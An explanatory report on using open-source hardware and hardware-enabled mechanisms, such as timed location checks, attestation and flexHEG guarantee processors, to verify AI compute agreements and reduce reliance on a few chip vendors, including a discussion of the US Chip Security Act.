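# Open-source hardware for verifying AI compute and reducing dependence on a few chip vendors

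## What open hardware is and how AI compute is checked

Open-source hardware is hardware whose design anyone may study, change and manufacture from published files. AI governance researchers propose it for two purposes. The first is to verify compliance with agreements. A state or company could fit its AI chips with monitoring equipment whose design is public, and use it to show a rival that it is keeping an agreement, without handing over its models or data. The second is to reduce dependence on the few firms that design and make AI chips.

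The usual definition of open hardware, from the Open Source Hardware Association (OSHWA), covers designs that anyone can "study, modify, distribute, make, and sell", with the source in the format that engineers prefer for making changes. A photograph of a circuit board would not qualify, even if the manufacturer posted it online. The term is harder to apply to chips, because they are designed and made in stages and different firms hold the rights to each stage. Many chips labeled "open source" are open at only one or two of those stages.

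### From instruction set to server

The top layer is the instruction set, the commands (add, load, jump) that software uses to control a processor. RISC-V is an open instruction set maintained by the nonprofit RISC-V International, and anyone may build processors for it without paying a fee. A company that builds one need not publish its design, and the source code "can be completely closed". An inspector who knows that a chip uses RISC-V therefore may still not be able to read its design.

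A chip's design begins as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the chip's digital logic by specifying what values it stores and how they change with each tick of the clock. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then translates this code into something a factory can make, as SemiAnalysis explains in *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon*. When people call a chip open source, they usually mean that its RTL is public. Nvidia does not publish the RTL for its data-center GPUs.

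*Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes Occamy, a research chip from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna. The working system has 432 small RISC-V cores, and anyone can download the RTL for its logic. But to manufacture the chip, the team used a commercial layout tool from Synopsys, standard cells (ready-drawn building blocks for logic) from Arm, a memory interface from Rambus and a GlobalFoundries factory. Anyone else who wanted to build the same chip from the RTL would need agreements with all four companies.

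The EDA software converts RTL into a list of logic gates and connections, then gives every gate and wire a position. The result is the layout, a set of geometric patterns, one for each physical layer of the chip. To draw it, the software needs the factory's process design kit (PDK), which holds the spacings the factory can print, electrical models of its transistors and usually a library of cells. Foundries, the companies that make chips to other firms' designs, have traditionally kept these kits secret. As a result, according to NLnet's *How Public Investment Has Grown Open Silicon*, a researcher who got a free tool to work with a foundry's kit could not share the fix, which "would live and die on their machine".

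Some foundries have since published kits. GlobalFoundries has one for its 180 nm process, and SkyWater and the German institute IHP each have one at 130 nm. The Chinese foundry ICsprout released a preview kit at 55 nm in October 2025 but forbade its use for commercial mass production. (These figures name manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers mean newer processes and denser chips.) Occamy needed a 12 nm process, and Nvidia's B200 GPU uses a TSMC process of the 4 nm class. Designers cannot close this gap themselves, as Scheffler and colleagues point out. A foundry with an advanced process would have to publish its kit.

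The foundry uses the layout to make masks, the plates that carry the pattern of each layer, and prints the patterns onto silicon wafers over hundreds of processing steps. Even an open PDK describes only what the factory can print. The factory's recipes remain secret, and the masks normally stay on its premises. A designer can publish the final layout file, but that does not show that the finished silicon matches it.

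The next step is packaging, which in large accelerators combines several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, with stacks of memory on a shared base called an interposer. Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Open chiplet design* (2026) announced an open kit from IHP for designing such assemblies. Its developers found no comparable open kit with a route to manufacture, and they present theirs as a foundation for research, not a finished product. The circuits that carry signals between chiplets and memory are harder to make open. They are partly analog, so an expert has to fit them to a particular manufacturing process and set of tools, and Scheffler and colleagues think they may be the biggest hurdle. Open designs often use slower, purely digital links instead, which is a serious drawback for AI work because it constantly moves data in and out of memory.

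The finished chip then needs firmware, the low-level code that starts and manages it. Open firmware has published source code and a way to confirm that the code on the device came from that source. Accelerator vendors usually keep their firmware closed and decide which versions the chip will accept. A server also contains ordinary processors, network cards and power controllers, many with their own firmware, so an open server would need published board designs and code for these parts too.

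A few chips are open from RTL through design tools to PDK. The largest when it appeared was Basilisk (Sauter, Benz and colleagues, 2025), which has a single 64-bit core, runs Linux, and reaches 62 MHz at its normal voltage. At its most efficient, it performs 18.9 million arithmetic operations per second per watt on matrix multiplication. Occamy, an accelerator, performs 39.8 billion, about 2,100 times as many. Most of this gap comes from Basilisk's old 130 nm process and from comparing a general-purpose processor with an accelerator. The open tools explain little of it. After adjusting for the manufacturing process, Sauter and colleagues found Basilisk only about a tenth slower than a related chip laid out with commercial software.

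In return, Basilisk lets outsiders repeat and check every design step without a proprietary tool. Beginners can also do work at this scale. In the university course behind *Croc* (2026), 65 students completed 33 projects on an open 130 nm process. Of those projects, 30 produced manufacturable layouts and five became chips. The first chip tested performs like a microcontroller, the kind of small processor that runs a household appliance. That might be enough for a component that stores keys and checks signatures, but it is far from enough for training an AI model.

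### Accelerators, clusters and FLOP

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU or Google's TPU, built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Operators mount several accelerators in a server, stack servers in racks, and connect racks with fast networking to form a cluster. A data center is a building that houses one or more clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls compute use "large-scale" when it would occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. Frontier developers were already well past that level in 2025. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s as an example of what a frontier developer uses.

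The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at low precision. At that speed, one chip would take about 1,600 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 chips would take about two months. Real training runs take longer because their chips run below peak speed.

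A limit in FLOP should also state the precision of the numbers, because the same chip can do more operations per second at lower precision. In matrix multiplication, Occamy performs 686 billion operations per second with 64-bit numbers and 4.1 trillion with 8-bit numbers, about six times as many.

Compute appeals to people who design verification schemes because it is hard to hide or copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad, whereas a large cluster takes up space and draws a lot of power. O'Gara and colleagues also cite an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules could exempt nearly all other chips. That holds only while the threshold stays high. Baker and colleagues estimate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the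 computing power of 33 H100s, so a rule that covered a few dozen accelerators would start to reach consumer equipment.

### How a distant machine can give evidence

The prover is the party whose compute is being checked, and the verifier is the party checking it. They might be an AI company and a regulator, or two governments. The verifier usually cannot monitor every machine in person, and the prover will not hand over its models, so most proposals combine a few techniques from computer security.

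A cryptographic hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file of any length. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. *Reproducibility in open-source RISC-V HW flows* (Kourzanov and Anmol, 2026) uses hashes to show that two laboratories have run the same tests of an open processor design. The system hashes the tools, the build instructions and the outputs, so a difference in any of them produces a mismatch. It covers simulation and testing so far, and layout is left for future work. An AI developer could similarly give a verifier the hash of a model today, and an inspector could use it months later to confirm that the model they are shown is the same one.

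A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a private key, which never leaves the signing device. Anyone may have the matching public key and use it to check the signature. Suppose a sealed power meter in a data center signs the reading "400 kilowatts at noon". If the operator changes 400 to 300, the verifier's check fails. The signature shows only that this meter's key signed this exact reading, not that the meter measured correctly.

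The root of trust is a small secure circuit that guards the private key and starts the chain of checks by verifying the first code a device runs. One definition in the *roots of trust* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, is "A starting point that is implicitly trusted." No lower layer can check the root of trust, which is why engineers have published designs for this part in particular, such as OpenTitan.

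In secure boot, the root of trust checks the signature on the first piece of firmware when the device powers on. That firmware then checks the next piece, and the process halts if any check fails. If an operator tries to hide a training run by installing firmware with the activity log removed, the altered code lacks a valid signature, so the chip does not start. Baker and colleagues note that the hardware vendor typically holds the authority to sign firmware, though it may be feasible to transfer it to a verifier. Secure boot on an ordinary GPU therefore protects the vendor's choice of software, which a foreign government has no particular reason to trust.

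Secure boot acts inside the machine, and attestation reports the result to an outside verifier. The verifier sends a fresh random number; the device hashes the software it is running, signs the hash together with the number, and returns both. The random number prevents the device from replaying an old answer. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet specification, gives the example of a healthcare system that releases patient records only to machines known to be in a good state. For AI, a verifier might accept usage logs only from accelerators that attest to running the agreed logging firmware.

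Confidential computing adds secrecy by running a program in an encrypted, attested part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read. A developer could load an encrypted model, an evaluator could load encrypted test questions, and both could examine in advance the program that runs the model on the questions. The hardware runs that program and signs the result, and neither side sees the other's input. To limit leaks, they can restrict the output to "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Rival states would want stronger protection. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers can break current implementations, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the technique would withstand every state-level attacker.

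### Reporting, verification and enforcement

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations and a company declares a run of half that size. The declaration is reporting. Executive Order 14110 required little more than that, and the UN board holds that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. Verification means finding out whether the declared figure is true, for instance from signed logs. Enforcement is the response if the run turns out to have exceeded the cap.

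In nuclear affairs, different bodies handle verification and enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies what states declare and refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. AI hardware could do both jobs. O'Gara and colleagues use the term "hardware-enabled mechanism" for functions in AI hardware that serve policy goals, including both trustworthy reports of how a chip is used and licenses without which it will not run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) that could also do both. Its monitoring processor could sign a statement that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, and with different firmware it could also block a forbidden run. A government might well accept the signed statement but reject the power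 to block, because whoever controls the rules could use that power to switch off the government's data centers.

### Trust and independence are separate aims

FlexHEG also shows how an open design can support verification without reducing dependence on chip vendors. If all the design files for its monitor were public and it sat beside an Nvidia B200, engineers from two rival states could study the monitor, test samples and come to rely on its signed statements. The GPU would stay as closed as before, the owner would still buy it from Nvidia, and TSMC would still make it.

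By contrast, a university or a new company can take Occamy's RTL, change it and build an accelerator without Nvidia's permission. But Scheffler and colleagues describe no component that records workloads or signs statements about them. A foreign inspector could learn from the published files how the chips' logic works and still not know what the chips had computed.

Even Occamy's independence is partial, given its list of suppliers. Occamy peaks at 0.88 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with 40 trillion for Nvidia's B200. Ogopogo, a successor that exists only as a concept, would reach 10.3 trillion on TSMC's 7 nm process. Its designers calculate that it would deliver 19% more computing power per square millimeter than the B200 if both used that process. If they are right, open designers can already match Nvidia in the layout of digital logic but lack access to the newest factories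 and to fast memory interfaces. A monitoring chip needs these less, and its builders can accept an older process if that makes the chip easier to inspect.

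## Deciding what to verify and against whom

A monitoring chip is worth building only for claims that simpler methods cannot check. If a company says its building in Singapore holds 500 GPUs, an inspector can go there and count them, but cannot tell by looking which model they ran last March. The designers of a verification scheme therefore have to decide which claims matter and judge how hard the prover would try to cheat.

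### Five claims and the evidence for them

The table lists five claims that a verifier might want to check. The last column gives the weakest mechanism that would do if the prover broadly cooperates. (Training sets a model's weights, the numbers it learns from data. Inference means running the finished model.)

| Claim | Data the verifier needs | Weakest mechanism that would do |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is at the declared site | The chip's identity and how quickly it answers a server at a known place | A signed reply to a timed message, or an inspector who reads serial numbers |
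| The cluster has no more than a set number of chips | Chip count, power draw, network layout | A site visit, backed by an electricity meter |
| A training run stayed under a set number of FLOP | Number of chips, hours of use, top speed | A cloud company's billing records |
| The chips did inference, not training | Power, network and memory traffic over time | Software that classifies workloads from usage data |
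| The declared model ran | A hash of the weights and a log of the work | Recomputation of a sample of the log |

Ordinary records can provide much of the evidence needed to verify training compute. If a developer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, the rental records alone show that it stayed under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, because that many chips would need about two months to reach the cap even at peak speed. Cloud companies already keep such records for billing, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

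The records are much less useful if the developer owns its chips or rents from several companies at once. Training BLOOM, an open language model, took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, and Ansari cites a calculation that someone could have passed off the same work as 58 separate runs of 10²². To catch that, the verifier would need to combine records from every provider or have a meter on every chip, which is far harder to arrange.

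A correct compute total can also be a poor guide to what a model can do. A developer could train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller model that stays below the threshold. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally, so a cap on training runs barely restricts it. A verifier concerned with capabilities will have to test the model as well.

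Claims about cluster size used to be easy to verify. Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters with fast networking. That is roughly 50,000 H100s at peak speed, and a site that large is hard to hide. But developers no longer need all their chips in one place. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1, one of these models, synchronized only once every 38 minutes. An inspector who counted the chips at one site would have learned little about the size of the run.

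An electricity meter can show that a site is busy. BLOOM's training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady 150 kilowatts, but a climate simulation could draw the same amount. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings raise false alarms. Classifiers that also use network and memory data do better, and one set identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures.

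That figure is less impressive when training jobs are rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs and ten of them are undeclared training. A classifier that is right 95% of the time on both kinds would flag nine or ten of those, along with about 50 innocent jobs. The flags could help an inspector choose which jobs to look at, but a government could hardly accuse anyone based on them. No one has systematically tested how well these classifiers work when a developer disguises training as something else.

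Showing which model ran takes the most work. A developer can hand over a hash of the weights in advance, but the hash does not show that the chips used those weights. For inference, the verifier can run a few logged requests through the declared model and compare the answers. For training, proof-of-learning requires the developer to save snapshots of the weights and record the training data used between them. The verifier then reruns a few of these stretches and checks that each leads to the next snapshot. Ansari notes that current versions rely on heuristics and that nobody has proved them secure. Neither check would find a second model that the developer ran without logging it.

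### Who might cheat

Ansari sorts adversaries by resources into companies, well-funded non-state groups and states. This classification leaves out whether a state minds being caught, which greatly affects how much protection the hardware needs.

A company that wants to evade a rule, perhaps by splitting a job between clouds or loading altered firmware, will comply if complying is cheaper. Protection therefore has to make cheating expensive for every chip, not just the first. If defeating the lock on a $30,000 accelerator takes $200,000 of laboratory work, no smuggler would pay that for each chip. But if the work uncovers a software flaw that unlocks 10,000 chips, the cost falls to $20 apiece. Signed firmware and a separate key in each chip are the obvious defenses, and high-end accelerators already have some of these features.

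A state that cheats in secret has better tools. Its laboratories can open a chip's package, probe the wires and edit the circuits with a focused ion beam. But discovery could bring sanctions or lead the other side to abandon its own restraint, so the hardware doesn't have to survive this adversary's attack as long as the attack leaves traces that inspectors have a good chance of finding. If the state has tampered with 1% of its 100,000 declared chips, inspectors who examine 300 at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If they recognize tampering only half the time, their chance of catching the state drops to 78%.

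Ansari argues for this standard and compares it with how the IAEA works. Laboratory attacks are slow, so even a rich state could not easily alter thousands of chips one by one. Ansari considers a hidden change at the design stage or in the factory more serious, because it would reach every chip in a production run. A seal on the finished device would not reveal such a change.

A state may also stop caring whether it is caught. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month. An AI treaty could end the same way, with engineers openly cutting into the monitoring equipment. Evidence of tampering would then be useless, since the other parties would already know. The important questions would be whether the state ends up with working, unmonitored chips, and how soon.

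To prevent that, the device would have to erase its keys or disable the accelerator before the engineers got control, even though they would have thousands of samples to practice on and no reason to hide their work. This is much harder than leaving traces of tampering, and treaty partners may prefer to accept that the device will eventually fail and make sure they can respond in time. They also cannot assume they will face only one kind of state, because a government might cheat secretly for years and then leave the treaty openly.

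### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari, of the University of Chester, collected proposals from the literature of 2022 to 2026 and merged them into 20 mechanisms. Seven are for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Each has a grade based on technology readiness levels, a nine-step engineering scale that runs from a bare idea to a proven system.

| Grade | Readiness levels | Meaning | Examples |
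|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registries, location checks in software |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip compute metering, proof of training, flexHEG |
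| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only after several parties sign |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. Existing cloud records and access controls could be enough for a national regulator. For a multilateral treaty, Ansari lists six core mechanisms. Four require R&D: on-chip metering, proof of training, flexHEG and hardware off-switches. The other two, physical inspection and control of the chipmaking supply chain, can be deployed today in at least some form. Inspection is the only one of the six verification mechanisms with the top grade.

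The grades are rougher than the scale suggests. Ansari acknowledges assigning them alone from published work, without a panel of experts. The grading rules also conflict, because a grade should reflect the most advanced publicly documented state of a mechanism, but Ansari takes the more cautious view where sources disagree.

Ansari grades the software version of location checks as near-term. Yet Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, that engineers have demonstrated it on Nvidia H100s. Two people with knowledge of Google's operations also told Reuters that the company already tracks the location of its own AI chips. By Ansari's definition, working prototypes should earn the top grade. But Google tracks chips in its own data centers, where the operator is not trying to deceive it. The "near-term" grade seems about right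 for checks against a smuggler.

The same mechanism can therefore deserve different grades against different adversaries. Ansari grades workload classifiers this way, as deployable in cooperative clouds and near-term against evasion. But Ansari gives compute licensing the top grade for reporting, while also saying that none of the jurisdictions reviewed can independently check the figures developers report, so that grade shows only that a government can administer the reporting, not that anyone can verify what is reported.

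The gap for treaties is somewhat smaller than the list implies. An off-switch is a means of enforcement, so a treaty that leaves enforcement to governments could do without one. On-chip metering, proof of training and flexHEG overlap because each could support a claim about training compute, so one of them might be enough when combined with inspections for undeclared chips.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

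To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip took 1 millisecond, the signal traveled at most 200 km there and back, and the chip is within about 100 km of the server. It is probably closer, since cables rarely run straight and the chip needs some time to sign.

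The owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. A chip that should be in Singapore but is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fiber. If the rule requires an answer within 10 milliseconds, which corresponds to 1,000 km, the smuggled chip fails no matter what software its owner installs. A chip that is in Singapore has plenty of time to answer, even over a slow network.

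Radio and laser signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. Someone with a private microwave link could therefore meet the 10-millisecond limit from up to 1,500 km away. That is still well short of Shenzhen, but a careful verifier would use the larger figure.

The method is better at ruling out distant places than at telling neighbors apart. In November 2026, the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, introduced new license requirements for chips going to five countries with a higher risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Parts of Indonesia and Malaysia lie within 100 km of central Singapore, so one server there could not be used to tell which of the three countries a chip was in. More servers would narrow the area.

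Timing also locates only the key, not the rest of the chip. If an attacker extracts the key from a GPU, a small computer in Singapore can answer while the GPU works in Shenzhen. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, criticized an early draft of US legislation for not specifying how to verify location once the chip's secure environment was compromised. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline. An honest owner's chip might not reply either, because it is broken or still in its box, so a missing reply is only a reason to investigate.

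A chip can be where its owner says it is and still serve a forbidden customer over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule deals with this separately by restricting exports to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries of concern.

Cost estimates depend on what they include. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, considers a wider system in which physical inspections follow up the leads. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial".

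CSET compared methods of locating chips by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are, and rated timed messages above other remote methods, video inspections, and asking owners to mail chips in. Timed messages also scale better than physical inspections. CSET concludes that they would improve enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, but warns that their shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. Leads would be useful because the Bureau of Industry and Security has few people to follow chips through a long supply chain, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

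CSET recommends that regulators let companies try different methods before mandating one. It would also make one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and have a certified third party run the servers.

### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, location checks are close to becoming law. Eight members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 after reports of chip smuggling to China (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). That version would have required chipmakers to build in location verification. The March 2026 text, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), is looser.

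Rehman (2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered advanced chips when they go to or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Timed messages and periodic on-site audits would both qualify, and Commerce would choose the mechanism. Commerce would also have a year to issue a rule on reporting failed checks and signs of tampering. It would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and could require them up to two years after that.

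The May 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days for the basic requirement and one year for the assessment. It also said Commerce "shall" require suitable stronger mechanisms, where the later text says "may". Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, suspects that industry pressure caused the delays. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits. The objection is fair, because an owner who knows the date has time to fill empty racks with borrowed or fake chips.

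Supporters then attached the act to the annual defense bill, and a senior House Republican released that bill's text on December 8, 2026. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it within days. The bill was not yet law at the time of the report.

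The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, opposed the act. In March 2026 it called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, it has also argued that rushing complex and unproven security features into law could make foreign customers trust American chips less. Publishing the location software's source code would partly address this worry, because customers could check what the software sends back.

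Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia was more confident in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review on November 12, 2026 that company representatives responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

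So the account relies on one of the act's supporters, but it fits what Nvidia has said in public. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the act, quotes the company as calling location verification in software "technically feasible to develop". In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that monitors chips across data centers and could indicate which country they are in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. The company and its trade group may both be right, if the software is easy to write but nobody has yet tried it against smugglers on a large scale.

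Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip could not connect until someone had verified the license. A timed message can only show where a chip is, so this proposal would need a component that can disable the chip.

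## Designing an open processor that monitors an AI chip

FlexHEG is a design that tries to address two problems with components that monitor or control chips. A component that can disable a chip gives power to whoever controls it, and one that only reports on a chip is of little use if the owner can feed it false data. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, proposed the concept at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024), a short memo, set two requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the device, even by skilled physical tampering, without permanently disabling the accelerator, and the parties to an agreement should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

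*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described a possible design the same month. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), part of a longer study that ARIA commissioned, relaxed the first requirement. If the parties only want to verify past use, a casing that reveals tampering is enough. The accelerator has to disable itself only if the device must also guarantee how the owner will use it in future.

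The device has two main parts. A secure enclosure keeps attackers away from the electronics. Inside it, a guarantee processor collects data about the accelerator's work, compares it with the agreed rules and signs a statement of the result. The owner can pass this statement to a verifier.

### Five sources of data

The richest source of information is the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that hold a model's weights and intermediate results. A guarantee processor that can read this memory can take snapshots for later audits and check claims about the model's architecture. It could also record the kernels, the small programs that tell an accelerator to perform operations such as multiplying two matrices. This record is good evidence only if the accelerator executes the kernels it receives.

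Network traffic shows which accelerators are working together. This matters because each chip in a large training run, viewed alone, appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. Performance counters inside the chip can supply totals, such as the number of operations or memory accesses. Electrical power is a cruder measure, but it is hard to falsify without physically altering the equipment.

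Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several sources, because an attacker would then have to falsify all of them consistently. For example, if an operator deleted half the kernels from the record, the power readings would still show that the chip had drawn full power all night. They also prefer sources that work the same way on every brand of accelerator, so that engineers do not have to redesign the monitor for each one.

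### A small chip with a published design

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and Nvidia is unlikely to share the chip's design with rival governments. A guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler. It also does not have to compete on speed, so Petrie and Aarne expect that its designers could publish everything without giving away trade secrets. In practice that means the RTL and the firmware. An attacker who studied both would still lack the private key needed to sign a false statement.

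The accelerator's owner has as much reason as the verifier to want a published design, because the device will handle the owner's models and might be able to stop the owner's chips. Under the 2024 proposal by Petrie and colleagues, the device would send out only information that the owner had reviewed and approved. The owner could compile firmware updates from the published source code and run the whole system without an internet connection. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) included the absence of covert surveillance channels among the basic security requirements.

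The proposal also gives reasons for putting the guarantee processor on its own chip. Auditors who know little about the accelerator's supply chain can examine a separate chip more easily than a block inside a closed one, and engineers can reuse it with other accelerators. Baker and colleagues add that improving security features built into the AI chip may delay the whole product, which its maker will resist.

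But a separate chip is also easier to leave out. A smuggler could divert accelerators before anyone attached the monitor and use them without monitoring. The accelerator's designer could prevent this by making each accelerator unable to run without its own guarantee processor, but the scheme would then depend on the designer's cooperation again.

A small design does not guarantee security either. One hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken every hardware security module (a device built solely to protect cryptographic keys) they had got hold of.

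How small the processor can be depends on its tasks. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 identical processing units on a Blackwell GPU, though they say less capacity could work. Even on the slower H100, 1/192 of peak speed is about 10 trillion 8-bit operations per second, two and a half times what the open research accelerator Occamy achieves. A monitor that fast would itself be a sizable AI chip. A processor that kept tallies and signed statements could be far simpler, but it could recheck only a much smaller sample of the work.

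### Where to put the monitor

The guarantee processor's position determines which data it can read and whose help its builders need.

| Placement | Access to data | Main weakness | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on the accelerator die | Best, because signals stay inside the chip | Outsiders cannot easily audit it | Accelerator designer |
| Chiplet beside the die | Very good | Little space, and any delay slows the accelerator | Accelerator designer |
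| Network card | Traffic between servers, and memory through the server's internal connections | Misses faster links within a rack | Data-center operator and card maker |
| Server management module | Board power, possibly memory | Sits off the main data path, so false readings are easier | Data-center operator |
| Firmware on the accelerator's own controllers | Very good | Runs on a closed chip | Chip vendor, which must sign it |
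| Software on the server's processor | Code and data loaded for each job | The owner can run other software | Hardly anyone |

Building the monitor into the AI chip's own die offers the best security. An attacker would have to alter signals inside the chip, and nobody could divert chips before the monitor was added, because the factory prints both from the same masks. The designer could publish the monitor's design and keep the rest of the chip secret. But this option can't monitor existing chips, and a new chip takes years to design and come into wide use.

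Firmware could give similar access without new hardware. Nvidia GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small RISC-V cores, and the ones that run the GPU's system processor can reach everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. Nvidia could program such a core to act as a monitor, but a foreign auditor would have trouble confirming what the firmware does on a closed chip. An attacker with physical access can also install altered firmware and disturb the supply voltage just as the chip checks the firmware's signature, which can make the check pass on an unprotected device.

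Software is the quickest to deploy. With confidential computing, a program on the server's processor can record the code and data used in training and sign the record, but the owner can still run a different program without monitoring. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that researchers have broken Nvidia's confidential computing at low cost, and that Nvidia does not claim protection against advanced physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne think software may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. Software is also convenient for developing checks that will later run on dedicated hardware.

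Petrie and Aarne favor the network interface controller (NIC) for an outside group that wants to build flexHEG without waiting for Nvidia. The NIC is the card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Modern NICs already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and operators can replace them, as Amazon does in its racks of Nvidia GPUs. Amazon's Nitro system already uses such cards as a security boundary between customers.

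However, a monitor at the NIC can miss entire jobs. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 Blackwell GPUs with NVLink, a fast link that bypasses the NICs, so a job that fits in one rack would produce little or no traffic for the monitor to read. This hardly matters for a cap of 10²⁶ operations, because 72 chips at the H100's peak speed would take about 22 years to reach it, and the faster Blackwell chips would still take several years. But it is a serious problem for a rule about fine-tuning, which needs far less compute.

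One solution is to put the entire rack in a single enclosure, with a monitored card at every exit. Another is for the NIC to read the GPUs' memory directly. Those readings travel over PCIe, the standard connection between parts of a server, and pass through several other components, where a skilled attacker could perhaps falsify them.

### The interlock

An interlock is a component that all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through. An operator can send a false copy of the data to a monitor beside the data path while the real data goes elsewhere. Feeding false data to an interlock would spoil the computation, because the accelerator uses the data that passes through the interlock.

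The interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, so its designers do not need Nvidia's secrets and can adapt it to a new accelerator fairly quickly. But it has to keep up with the traffic, and may need replacing when the traffic grows. Petrie and Aarne prefer to give the guarantee processor access to a buffer on the data path and control of the encryption engine, and to leave the rest of the high-speed networking to other circuits.

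Controlling encryption also lets the guarantee processors decide which accelerators can work together. Suppose that accelerator A needs to send data to B and C. The encrypted cluster forms in seven steps:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which, using a unique ID for each.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists its own recipients. A's list contains B and C.
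3. A's guarantee processor obtains the public keys of B and C. It can request them from an outside authority, which may refuse or set limits on time and bandwidth, or find them in a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the engine that encrypts A's outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with B's public key and again with C's, and sends each its copy.
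6. B and C recover the session key with their private keys. They can also check that the authority approved the connection.
7. They load the session key into the engines that decrypt incoming data.

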